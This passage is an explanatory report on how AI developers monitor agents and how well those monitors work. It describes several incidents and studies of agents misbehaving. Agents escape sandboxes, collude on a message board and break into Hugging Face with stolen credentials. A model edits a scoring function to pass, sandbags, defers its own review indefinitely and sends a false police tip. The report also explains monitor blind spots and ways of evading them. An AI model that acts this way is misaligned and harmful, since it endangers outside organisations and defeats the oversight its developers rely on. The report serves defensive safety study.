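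Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both used probes to catch people misusing their models, passing suspicious cases to a language model. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) compares their papers. Anthropic's probes use all the layers of the model, and its system checks a user's request together with the answer to detect help with chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. Google DeepMind's probes use a single middle layer and check only the request, to detect people seeking help with cyberattacks. Known tricks for getting past such safeguards still worked more than 1 per cent of the time against every method Google DeepMind tried.

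These papers are good evidence that layered review is practical on a large service, but they provide less evidence about agents that go beyond their instructions. The purpose of a request for help with a weapon is often clear from one message, whereas an agent's purpose may become clear only over many steps. Neither paper addresses whether reinforcement learning could teach a model to evade the probes.

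### OpenAI's system in March 2026

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes OpenAI's earlier system for monitoring its internal coding agents, and mentions no such layers of increasing cost. After a session ended, a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of the company's strongest models, read the agent's tool calls and reasoning. It looked for behaviour that conflicted with the user's intent or with OpenAI's security and compliance rules, and sent suspicious cases to people.

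The system reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end. Over five months it covered tens of millions of trajectories (complete records of an agent's run) and produced about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. Moderate alerts came from at most about one in 10,000 trajectories. They averaged six or seven a day, few enough for a small team to read properly.

When the review comes half an hour after a session ends, the monitor reads the agent's first action up to 40 minutes after it happens in a ten-minute session, and up to ten and a half hours after in a ten-hour one. The system was therefore slowest for long jobs, in which an agent has the most time to do something unwanted. In the invented example of the network restriction, the agent would have got out long before the review began.

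The absence of alerts at the highest level was reassuring about the coding sessions that the system read, but it was no evidence about activity elsewhere, such as the unmonitored evaluations in which the Hugging Face break-in began four months later.

### The layers of the October system

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on 29 October 2026, describes a much larger system with four layers, followed by a human response.

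Layer 0 consists of activation probes. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI has set them to catch as many possible problems as they can, even though this causes false alarms. A random 5 per cent of the activity they don't flag also goes to the next layer. According to Diario TI (2026), this is because OpenAI is still finding out whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.

The sample is better for checking the probes than for catching a particular incident. If the probes miss one dangerous session, the sample has a 5 per cent chance of including it. If they miss the same kind of behaviour in 45 sessions, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 90 per cent (1 − 0.95⁴⁵). OpenAI can also use the sample to estimate how much the probes miss. Three real cases in the sample would suggest about 60 in all the unflagged activity, or more if the reviewer overlooks some.

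Layer 1 is an AI model that checks the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool calls for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation. It receives the same context that the agent had when it acted. This helps it judge whether the agent knew about a limit, but if that context no longer contains an early instruction, the reviewer may not have it either.

Layer 2 is an investigating agent that can read the monitored agent's entire history, check the purpose of an evaluation, and reconstruct the order of events. It can also write and run code in an isolated environment to examine evidence. There are two versions. The security investigator looks for incidents that may need someone to step in, such as a sandbox escape. The alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying even when there is no immediate danger. Keeping the two separate means nobody has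 to be woken for an interesting but harmless case.

Layer 3 handles sensitive activity, which includes internal Codex use, evaluations and reinforcement learning. It compares the transcript with network logs, other telemetry and information from past incidents before deciding whether to alert a person. A comparison of this kind exposed the unexplained upload in the seat-map example. Alignment reviewers at this layer also compare reports from different cases to find patterns that no single case would reveal. The security investigator in Layer 2 can alert people directly about activity that doesn't go through Layer 3.

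How quickly all this happens depends on the kind of activity. The table combines the accounts in NDTV Profit and Diario TI.

| Activity | What the Layer 1 reviewer reads | When it reads | When an alert can page a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier reinforcement learning | All monitored activity, without waiting for a probe | At the end of each turn, and whenever the agent summarises earlier work to save space | Any hour |
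| Internal Codex use | All monitored activity, without waiting for a probe | The same | Paging is off |
| Other monitored activity | Whatever the probes flag, plus a random 5% of the rest | After a probe alert or random selection | Working hours |

OpenAI doesn't use the probes on reinforcement learning or Codex activity. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity, which could mean that they would miss too much there or flag too much. OpenAI has an AI review all of this activity instead.

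A turn ends when the agent hands control back to the user, so reviewing only at the end of each turn works poorly for long jobs. Diario TI reports that METR and Redwood Research tested an earlier version of the system and found that an agent could put off its review indefinitely by continuing to act. Reviewing at each summary helps, because a long job eventually fills the model's context window and triggers a summary. OpenAI is also moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes for frontier reinforcement learning and Codex.

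Even that interval takes up much of the hour in the invented case. High-priority security alerts typically reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes. At worst, the first suspicious attempt comes just after a check, the next check comes 30 minutes later, and the alert arrives up to 15 minutes after that. This leaves the team about 15 minutes, minus the reviewer's reading time, to understand the case and stop the agent, which is enough only if someone is on duty.

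Outside frontier training, often nobody is available to respond to an alert immediately, because false alarms are too frequent for OpenAI to page people around the clock for every alert. Someone who works 40 hours a week is away for about three-quarters of the week, and an alert at six on a Friday evening could wait 63 hours for someone who returns at nine on Monday. Help Net Security reports that only alerts rated P0, OpenAI's highest severity level, page the security team immediately.

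OpenAI partly addresses this by having software respond first. Some critical alerts can already pause the affected activity during an investigation, and the company is working on a safeguard that would pause it if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. At present an agent can keep running until somebody stops it. Under the planned rule, a false alarm that nobody dismissed in time would stop the agent until somebody restarted it. Losing a weekend's work on a coding job is acceptable if it avoids a possible break-in, but automatically pausing an agent that keeps a hospital's booking system running could itself do harm.

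During training, the system runs alongside the work without delaying it. According to NDTV Profit, when a training sample triggers a misalignment monitor, OpenAI leaves its reward unchanged and keeps the sample in training. The company does this to avoid teaching models to hide their misconduct, as happened in its earlier experiment. But a trick that earned a high score still earns it, so training can strengthen the behaviour until someone fixes the faulty task. Fast review therefore matters even when no outsider is at risk.

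OpenAI also runs a version of the system for external use of models that cross its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, as GPT-6 Astra does. In this version, flagged cases don't routinely go to OpenAI's reviewers. Where automatic intervention is available, the system can pause the conversation and give the user information to review, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. Triage and response times therefore depend on the customer. A bank with a security team on duty all night may triage and respond faster than OpenAI does. A small firm that never set up the alerts relies on whoever is using the agent.

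### The escape in September 2026

OpenAI has one published case of this system working on a live incident, in which a model in training escaped through DNS and reached an outside chatbot. The times come from NDTV Profit and Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Start | The model reaches the live internet |
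| Within 15 minutes | The monitoring system flags the breach |
| Three minutes after the alert | A person begins to review it, with the training run still under way |
| Afterwards | OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on its frontier models and strengthens containment |

A person was therefore looking at the case within 18 minutes of the escape. Neither account gives the time it then took to stop the model, so the last term in the formula is unknown.

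Whether this was fast enough depends on the harm. A DNS query takes a fraction of a second, so the monitors couldn't have prevented the first contact with the outside world. If the model had sent something confidential in its first message, 18 minutes would have been far too slow. But an attack on another organisation usually takes many further steps. If an attack were as slow as the Hugging Face break-in, which took more than 30 hours, 18 minutes would leave ample time. When OpenAI replayed the July activity through its new monitors, the alert to the security team came about 30 minutes after the escape.

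The conditions in September were also favourable. The escape took place in frontier training, the one kind of activity for which OpenAI's October description allows paging at any hour. Under those rules, the same alert from another kind of activity on a Saturday night might have waited until Monday. One success also can't establish a detection rate, because an escape that the monitors missed would appear in such an account only if someone found it another way.

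The pause gave OpenAI time to close the gap in its containment. The company now cuts the whole group of training computers off from the internet, a restriction that doesn't depend on anyone reacting within minutes. It also has teams of its strongest models continually try to get out, so that people can find weaknesses before a model in training does.

### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind review live

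Comparing the three companies, Diario TI (2026) describes Anthropic's approach as mostly after the fact. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, with data up to 15 July, describes an automated system that reads transcripts of internal use once the work is done. The system's monitors are weaker models than the ones they watch. A separate monitor searches training data for reward hacking, and Anthropic says it doesn't train its models against this monitor. For some traffic, including the agents' intrusions during cybersecurity evaluations, the company reviews only a random sample of 0.2 per cent.

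When METR reviewed the risk report in October, it found that human review lagged by days, longer than the AI monitor takes. A faster monitor would hardly shorten the total delay, since human triage takes up nearly all of it. METR judged the risk to be low, but mainly because the models' abilities are limited and less because of the safeguards. If METR is right, Anthropic needs to shorten the delay before its models become much more capable.

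On 18 July, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia, and the company didn't discover it until 28 September, 72 days later. By then it was too late to recall the message, and the police could already have acted on it. A blocking check on outgoing forms might have stopped the tip. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations, which prevents this particular harm without requiring faster review.

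Google DeepMind's roadmap of 18 June 2026 treats agents as potential insider threats, much as a company's security team might treat an employee with access to sensitive systems. It proposes measuring monitoring by its coverage, ability to detect problems and response time. Response time matters because a monitor that is excellent at detecting problems can still be too slow to work in real time.

Google DeepMind used an internal prototype to review about a million coding-agent tasks without delaying them, then drew on it to build a live monitor for one agent, Gemini Spark. Most of the flagged events were misunderstandings or excessive eagerness. Reviewing past tasks first is sensible because a company can learn what its false alarms look like before they interrupt anyone.

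It's harder to judge how well the live monitor works. John Flynn, a security executive at Google DeepMind, told Fortune that parts of the plan were already in use, but the company hasn't said which. Diario TI found no published outside review of Google DeepMind's system like METR's reviews of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. On the published evidence, OpenAI has the most extensive near-real-time monitoring of the three, Google DeepMind has a live monitor for at least one agent, and Anthropic relied mainly on later review up to July.

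### Early warning from an unfinished job

The monitors described so far look for signs that something has already gone wrong. If a monitor could predict trouble from the first part of a transcript, people would have more time to respond.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, tried to learn such predictions from records that say only whether the agent eventually succeeded. After step *t*, their monitor estimates

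r = P(the run ends in failure within H more steps | the task and steps 1 to t)

and raises an alert when r first reaches a set threshold. H is the warning horizon. With H = 3, the monitor predicts failure within three steps, and with no limit on H it predicts whether the run will fail at all. The researchers obtained training examples by cutting completed runs off at each step and labelling the partial runs according to what happened next.

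For each step, software extracts the action, the tool, the result and other details, and turns them into a list of numbers based on the words they contain. A small neural network reads these lists in order and updates its estimate after each one. A language model helps write the extraction software beforehand, but the monitor doesn't call one while the agent is running. Each update takes the same amount of computation however long the job becomes, which suits the low-compute first layer of a larger system.

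In one example, an agent had to restore picture messaging on a customer's phone. It called a tool that didn't exist and repeated several repairs, but never changed the network mode, the setting that mattered. PrefixGuard raised its first alert at step 13, and the run failed at step 20. A person who looked at the run when the alert came could have suggested checking the network mode.

The researchers tested the method on four benchmarks with 17 agent programs and 39 underlying models. They set the threshold so that the monitor would wrongly flag about 10 per cent of successful runs. At that threshold, it caught between 56.1 and 93.0 per cent of failed runs, averaged over the horizons, depending on the benchmark.

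Recall, the share of failures caught, is a poor measure of early warning on its own. On three of the four benchmarks, two older, simpler detectors caught 81 to 100 per cent of failures on average, but their alerts came just before the run ended. The average lead was 0.15 to 0.39 for PrefixGuard and 0.03 to 0.12 for the older detectors. These figures appear to be shares of a run's length. If so, a 20-step run would have three to eight steps left after PrefixGuard's alert, and at most about two after the others. With a longer horizon, warnings came earlier but sometimes fewer failures were caught, so an operator has to decide which matters more.

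A general-purpose language model did much worse as an early-warning monitor. Without special training, DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked a sample of 200 partial runs by risk no better than one of the simple statistical methods, and it needed a model call at every step. This supports starting with specialised checks that need little compute, though a stronger model with better instructions might narrow the gap.

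PrefixGuard predicts whether an agent will fail at its task, but an agent can succeed by breaking the rules. The OpenAI agent that got into the Medicare portal would have counted as successful if it had found the spending figure it was looking for. Huang and colleagues found milder cases in their own data. They reduced the monitor's learned patterns to a small diagram of states and checked it against five rules for a retail customer-service agent. The agent had broken a rule in 21 of the 265 runs that the benchmark counted as successful. A monitor trained only on success and failure would learn to treat such runs as safe, so a company that wants early warning of misconduct needs examples labelled for misconduct, or explicit rules.

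Whoever receives an early warning must also decide whether to act on it at once, because agents often correct their own mistakes and every interruption takes somebody's time. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,259 transcripts of agents that used websites and desktop software, and identified 1,403 errors. The agents recovered from 725 of them (52 per cent) without help, often within a few steps. In one case, an agent looking for flights typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar, noticed the problem a step later, and reopened the airline's site three steps after that.

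Agents recovered from 55 per cent of errors in the desktop tasks but only 33 per cent in a separate set of web tasks. Some of this difference may reflect gaps in the records, because the web transcripts had no screenshots and the researchers counted a recovery only when they could find evidence of it. The agents used models older than GPT-6 Astra, so current agents may recover more often.

A simple rule can express the choice between waiting and stepping in. If p is the probability that the agent recovers by itself, L is the loss if it doesn't, and C is the cost of an interruption, then stepping in is worthwhile when

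(1 − p) × L > C

With the study's overall rate of 52 per cent, the loss from the error has to be more than about twice the loss from interrupting the agent. A better estimate of p for each error would avoid many needless interruptions. Duan and colleagues' method, ReCoF, uses the task and up to five recent steps to predict whether the agent will recover. On a measure that gives equal weight to errors that agents recover from and errors that they don't, it scored on average 9.02 per cent higher than the best competing method. This is a relative gain, so a score of 0.60 would rise to about 0.65.

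The study also found that agents that had recovered from one error tended to handle later errors of the same type better. Interrupting an agent immediately may therefore deprive it of experience that would help later in the same job. This applies to mistakes that an agent can undo, such as typing in the wrong box. In the email case, the agent can't recover once it has sent the customer list, so p is zero and L is large. The company should stop the email even if the check also delays many harmless messages.

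## How often AI reviewers are right

It is acceptable for a check on outgoing email to hold up harmless messages, because a person can release one in seconds. Each alert from an AI model that reviews whole transcripts takes much more work to handle, and the model may read millions of transcripts to find the few that matter. The model's recall is the share of serious transcripts it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless ones it flags. The people who handle the alerts also care about its precision, the share of flagged transcripts that are serious.

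### Why rare misconduct is hard to find

Suppose a company has 10 million transcripts, 100 of which contain serious misconduct, and its AI reviewer has a recall of 95 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent. The reviewer flags 95 of the serious transcripts, along with about 50,000 of the other 9,999,900. A person who opens one of its alerts at random has about a 1 in 527 chance of finding serious misconduct.

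In general,

precision = (s × recall) ÷ (s × recall + (1 − s) × false-alarm rate)

where s is the share of transcripts that are serious, here 0.00001. This is Bayes' rule again, with s as the prior and the alert as the evidence. When s is this small, improving the false-alarm rate helps far more than improving recall. Perfect recall would add five true alerts, while halving the false-alarm rate would remove 25,000 false ones. For half the alerts to be genuine, the reviewer could wrongly flag only about one harmless transcript in 105,000. Even confirming such a low rate takes a big test. To be 95 per cent confident of it, testers would need to run about 315,000 harmless transcripts without a single false alarm.

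Companies with layered review pass the alerts to a second reviewer. This reviewer might, for example, have a recall of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

| Stage | Serious transcripts | Harmless transcripts | Share that are serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the first reviewer | 95 | about 50,000 | 0.19% |
| Flagged by both reviewers | about 86 | about 500 | about 15% |

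At ten minutes per alert, one person working full-time would need more than four years to check the first reviewer's alerts, and about two and a half weeks to check those left after the second reviewer. But adding the second reviewer means the company misses another nine or ten serious cases.

The last row optimistically assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by the first doesn't make one by the second more likely. A harmless transcript that one reviewer wrongly flags often looks suspicious for a reason, perhaps because it records an authorised security test, and the other reviewer may well flag it too. If the second reviewer wrongly flags 20 per cent of the first one's false alarms instead of 1 per cent, 10,000 false alerts remain and precision falls below 1 per cent.

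The reviewers may also miss the same misconduct. To catch the five cases that the first reviewer missed, the company could have both models read everything and investigate whatever either of them flags. If their errors were independent, the two models would together miss only one serious case in 200. But if the second model misses the same five cases, the company pays for a second review that only adds false alarms.

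A shared blind spot can also go unnoticed by the company. Suppose 40 of the 100 serious transcripts involve a kind of misconduct that neither model recognises and that wasn't in either model's tests. In the layered arrangement, only about 51 serious cases would then reach a person, although the company would expect 86 from the test results. Two models from the same developer may be especially likely to share a blind spot. A rule that checks network logs will also have gaps, but probably different ones.

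False alarms can be much rarer than in this example. OpenAI's earlier monitor for coding agents raised moderate alerts on at most about one trajectory in 10,000, and according to IT Brief UK, many of those alerts came from red-teaming, in which staff provoke bad behaviour to test the defences. But a low number of alerts doesn't show that recall is high, because a company can always get fewer alerts by raising the alert threshold.

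### A test of AI auditors

To measure both rates, researchers need transcripts that have already been labelled. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) uses MALT, a collection of transcripts of frontier models working on two of METR's benchmarks, HCAST and RE-Bench. In October 2025, METR had people label some of these transcripts for misbehaviour, then tested whether AI models could find the same cases. Hall and Thompson repeated the test with two of METR's original auditors, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

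At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80 per cent of the sandbagging. In one case they caught, OpenAI's o3 had to build a system that solves a programming problem. After finding that it shared some software with the grading program, o3 edited the scoring function so that every submission would pass. All the auditors and the human reviewers classified this as reward hacking.

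That case was easy because o3 explained the trick in its chain of thought. The transcripts also date from 2025 or earlier, and models such as Astra now write less revealing reasoning, so recall may be lower on current agents. Another weakness of the sandbagging figure is that most of the cases were synthetic. Testers typically instructed a model to sabotage its task and then edited those instructions out of its reasoning. A model that sandbagged without being told to might leave different or fewer traces.

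Hall and Thompson also tried Fable 5 and Opus 5, but both models refused to label any of the transcripts. The researchers suspect a different prompt would have worked, but they kept close to METR's wording to make the results comparable. A company that relies on one model for its reviews has to plan for refusals, because an unreviewed transcript can easily be mistaken for one that raised no concern.

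A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent is workable if misconduct is common. If half the runs contain cheating, as in some of the benchmarks Goodfire examined, an auditor that catches 95 per cent of it would be correct in 19 out of 20 alerts. The same false-alarm rate would produce half a million false alerts among the 10 million transcripts in the example above. Hall and Thompson found that the harder they tried to catch every problem, the more false alarms they had to review. They conclude that the auditors aren't feasible where a company must catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is.

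The second half of that conclusion needs a qualification. If an auditor's two rates are known, a company can correct for its errors:

estimated share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

Suppose an auditor with 80 per cent recall and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate flags 8 per cent of sessions. The estimated share of sessions with misconduct is (0.08 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05), or 4 per cent, even though nobody knows which of the flagged sessions are the bad ones. This method works well when misconduct occurs in a few sessions out of every hundred, but it is too imprecise when misconduct occurs in one out of 100,000. If the true false-alarm rate were 5.1 per cent instead of 5, the estimate would be wrong by about 0.13 percentage points, more than a hundred times the true share.

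### METR's use of AI analysts

METR had no labelled answers to compare with when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and a copy of the agents' message board, which had 1.2 million entries. Even if each transcript were only one million tokens long, reading the transcripts alone would take one person more than thirty years full-time.

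The investigators therefore delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed subagents of their own. OpenAI raised METR's processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute during the work. METR estimates that the analysis used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free.

These analysis agents made mistakes that METR didn't notice for some time. One left out a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Together the agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and didn't necessarily make the most important findings stand out.

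The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents whose transcripts they were reading. During the attack, an agent used stolen credentials to propose malicious code to one of Hugging Face's private repositories, under a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When METR had another analysis agent review the case, it suggested that the original account might have been too harsh, partly because the attacker had approval from "the board". That approval came from other agents involved in the attack, on their own message board.

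The second reading made the error worse because both analysts ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and shared a blind spot. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack also ran on that model. METR didn't catch its analysis agents lying, but says it might not have noticed if they had lied. Hall and Thompson have begun to study whether models are more lenient towards others from the same company.

METR checked some of the work against independent facts. It drew 100 random messages from the board and searched its transcripts for the action that had written each one. It concluded that the transcripts covered a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about six percentage points either way. METR also tested its reconstructed timestamps against the exact times of 20 tool calls, which OpenAI had retrieved.

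Judgements about the agents' reasons were much harder to check, because a short passage rarely made sense without a lot of surrounding text. METR spot-checked as much as it could, but some of its anecdotes rest on summaries that nobody fully verified. Its counts of agents and messages are therefore more trustworthy than its descriptions of what the agents were thinking. METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that people alone could not have done a similar investigation in the time available.

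An AI reviewer with unreliable verdicts can still be useful if it ranks the right transcripts near the top. Anthropic tested its pre-release audit on three models set up to sabotage their work. The automated auditor on its own identified only one. A person who read some of the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour caught the other two. Three models is a very small sample, but the result supports having people read the top-ranked transcripts even when the AI reports nothing wrong.

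### Testing a monitor when nobody knows the true number

Recall is the share of all serious cases that the reviewer catches. In real use, nobody knows how many serious cases there are, so a company has to estimate recall indirectly.

The most common way to test a monitor is to run it on staged transcripts that contain misconduct and count how many it flags. Testers know the right answer for each transcript, so they can calculate recall exactly, but only for the staged cases. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that OpenAI had previously used in production. They kept the tasks the same and changed only how they generated the misconduct, and the monitor missed anywhere from under 1 per cent to 23 per cent of cases.

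A company that had run only the easiest version of this test would have thought its monitor nearly perfect. The true figure could also be higher than 23 per cent, since real misconduct may be harder to detect than anything the testers came up with. Staged transcripts can also be unrealistically easy to flag. Some contained reasoning about a "side task" that appeared nowhere in the instructions the monitor could see, which would make any reader suspicious. Griffin and colleagues argue that a company must explain why its staged cases are informative about real ones, and they consider this an unsolved problem.

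When employees report misconduct by agents they are using, the company can test its monitor on real behaviour by checking whether it had flagged the same sessions. OpenAI says that its earlier monitor had flagged every such case, as well as others that might have escaped notice. Suppose there were 20 reports, drawn at random from all serious cases. A monitor with a recall of only 86 per cent would still have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging all 20. The reports are also unlikely to be a random sample, because employees can report only what they notice. Misconduct that is too subtle for the person using the agent to notice may also escape the monitor, and this method can't measure how much of it there is.

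The company can avoid that bias with a random audit, in which people closely read transcripts chosen at random, whether or not the monitor flagged them. But serious cases are again too rare for this to work well. If people read 10,000 of the 10 million transcripts in the example, they have about a one in ten chance of seeing any of the 100 serious ones. If they find none, they can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.03 per cent, but that still allows for as many as 3,000 serious transcripts among the 10 million. Random audits can therefore reveal common problems that the monitor misses, but they are a poor way to measure its recall for rare ones.

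The company can learn more from the same amount of reading by sampling more of the sessions where misconduct is more likely, such as those in which a system refused the agent access, and giving each of those sessions less weight in the final estimate. Even a careful reader will miss misconduct that left no trace in the transcript.

The company can also replay past incidents through a new monitor, as OpenAI did with the July break-in. This tests the monitor on real misconduct, with all its complexity. But a company can replay only the incidents that someone discovered, which tend to be the more conspicuous ones. A developer who studied an incident while building the monitor should expect the monitor to catch it, so success is weak evidence that it will catch the next one. Griffin and colleagues also point out that an already deployed model may behave differently from the new agent the company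 wants to monitor.

Even together, these methods don't give a single trustworthy figure for recall, but they fail in different ways, so a company learns more from using several. For example, if a monitor catches 99 per cent of staged cases and a small random audit then finds two serious cases the monitor missed, the staged cases were probably too easy.

### What companies report

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines what developers publish about their after-the-fact monitoring. It identifies only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had published anything about it. Both test their monitors with staged transcripts. The paper concludes that outsiders can't judge from the published information how effective either company's monitoring is overall.

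Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag staged transcripts. But later filters can discard a flagged transcript, and Anthropic doesn't report how many staged cases reach a person. GovAI also objects to OpenAI's comparison with employee reports, which means little if employees catch only the obvious cases.

GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of model outputs they monitor in each kind of deployment, the share of staged cases that reach human review, and the share of those that reviewers escalate. Multiplying the three gives a rough estimate of how much misconduct leads to action. METR, an outside group, has estimated that 75 to 94 per cent of OpenAI's internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring, for models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. If, for illustration, 86 per cent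 of monitored misconduct reached human reviewers and they escalated 90 per cent of it, the company would act on between 58 and 73 per cent of all misconduct, assuming misconduct is equally common in monitored and unmonitored traffic.

GovAI also wants companies to report how long attacks take to detect, and to make their staged attacks resemble the real attacks they worry about. If they don't resemble those attacks, the second and third shares aren't informative, and Griffin and colleagues' results suggest how far off those shares could be.

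The five recommendations omit the false-alarm rate, which a company should also publish. A person who has dismissed hundreds of false alerts in a row may well dismiss the next one without reading it carefully. To measure escalation realistically, a company would have to mix staged cases with ordinary alerts without telling the reviewers. If it gave them a batch of staged cases and told them it was a test, they would probably do much better than on a normal working day.

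## How actions go unmonitored

Recall, precision and the false-alarm rate measure how well a monitor classifies the transcripts it reads. A harmful action can also go unstopped because no monitor reads the transcript, or because nobody responds to the alert.

### Coverage and what has to follow it

*Coverage* is the share of agent activity that a monitor examines. The company decides which activity is *eligible* for review, but monitors may examine only some of it because of sampling, faults or delays. To stop a harmful action, a monitor must also flag it, and a person or program must act on the flag before the harm happens.

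Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ticket company's agents take 1,000 actions in a year that the company would want to stop.

| Step | Share that passes | Actions left |
|---|---|---|
| The activity is eligible for review | 85% | 850 |
| A monitor reads it | 90% | 765 |
| The monitor flags it | 90% | about 689 |
| Somebody acts on the flag in time | 70% | about 482 |

The company stops about 48 per cent of these actions (0.85 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7), although no single share looks alarming. Its coverage is 76.5 per cent, the product of the first two shares. A monitor with perfect recall would raise the share of actions stopped only to about 54 per cent, while acting on every flag in time would raise it to about 69 per cent.

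Recall on real traffic is the hardest of the four shares to measure. OpenAI acknowledged when it described its earlier monitor in March 2026 that it could not yet measure this recall with confidence, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand.

The multiplication also assumes that harmful actions are spread evenly over the company's activity. If half of them happen in the 15 per cent that isn't eligible for review, the company stops only about 28 per cent of them. The spread could realistically be uneven, because companies tend to monitor familiar work before experiments, and models are more likely to do something unexpected in an experiment. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the company had focused its monitoring of reasoning more on internal coding than on research. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were part of a research evaluation.

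### The Hugging Face incident

The evaluation was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent is given software with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it ran them without the filters that normally stop dangerous cyber activity. The runs began on 7 July 2026 and involved tens of thousands of agents. Most of the trouble came from a very persistent research model, trained to be that way, that was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol and that OpenAI never meant to release. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without access to the internet.

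Some of the tasks were impossible because nobody can exploit the software in the way the tasks specify. Of the 898 tasks, there were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22 per cent of the tasks but 93 per cent of those the agents later discussed with one another, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents that were allowed to do more reasoning were more likely to join those discussions.

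On 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these tasks left a request for help in a software service that all the agents shared. Other agents found it, and within a few hours more than 50 of them had exchanged over a thousand messages. METR found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. Agents had also found a way onto the internet. From 11 to 13 July, about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems, took a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

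The agents were apparently trying to get a passing score. Within hours of setting up their message board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without exploiting anything. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, hoping to find records of other ExploitGym runs there. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' search for solutions online, though it also describes their preoccupation with the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained the flag, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

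Over the following days, many agents drifted further from their assignments. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, because the results might help other agents. One wrote in its reasoning: "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary." Agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and joined in anyway. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack started, more than 90 per cent took part. A few refused, and some objected to particular tactics.

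OpenAI already used monitors that read models' reasoning in many of its frontier training runs and most internal coding, but not in these evaluations. The agents also lacked the standard instructions and the action-by-action reviewer that OpenAI uses in its products. In later experiments, which the technical report calls preliminary, ExploitGym agents with the setup and instructions of a released product were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure, so monitoring was not the only way to reduce the danger.

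People did notice parts of what was happening, some of them weeks before the attack. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | Training continues |
| 27 June | A security tool flags a scan of OpenAI's research network, and responders trace it to ExploitGym agents using a message board | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
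| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that someone has taken administrator control of the shared service | OpenAI rebuilds the service, and cyber evaluations resume on 7 July |
| 13 July | Hugging Face has detected an intruder and cuts off its access | Hugging Face announces the intrusion on 16 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flags unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI begins stopping the ExploitGym runs |
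| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face find that they are investigating the same stolen credentials | OpenAI announces its involvement on 21 July |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The alert of 27 June was one it failed to act on. A tool detected the agents, and staff understood which evaluation they came from and that they were using a message board, but the run continued. Eight days later, the leaders who were handling the outage and deciding whether to restart the evaluations did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered.

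After the attack on Hugging Face, agents went on to attack OpenAI's own research systems, and this later activity, not the earlier attack, set off the security tool's alert on 19 July. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of its part in the Hugging Face attack only from Hugging Face, whose investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their records.

### What the replay shows

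OpenAI later ran newer monitors over records of the July activity. In August it said they would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. By October it put the lead time at more than 30 hours, according to Diario TI.

The agents first extracted credentials from Hugging Face's servers early on 11 July UTC. Thirty hours earlier was late on 9 July, the day an agent broke out of its sandbox and got past the network controls. But according to the technical report, agents had already reached a public website just after midnight on 8 July, about 76 hours before the extraction. A monitor that reacted to that contact would have given more than three days' warning.

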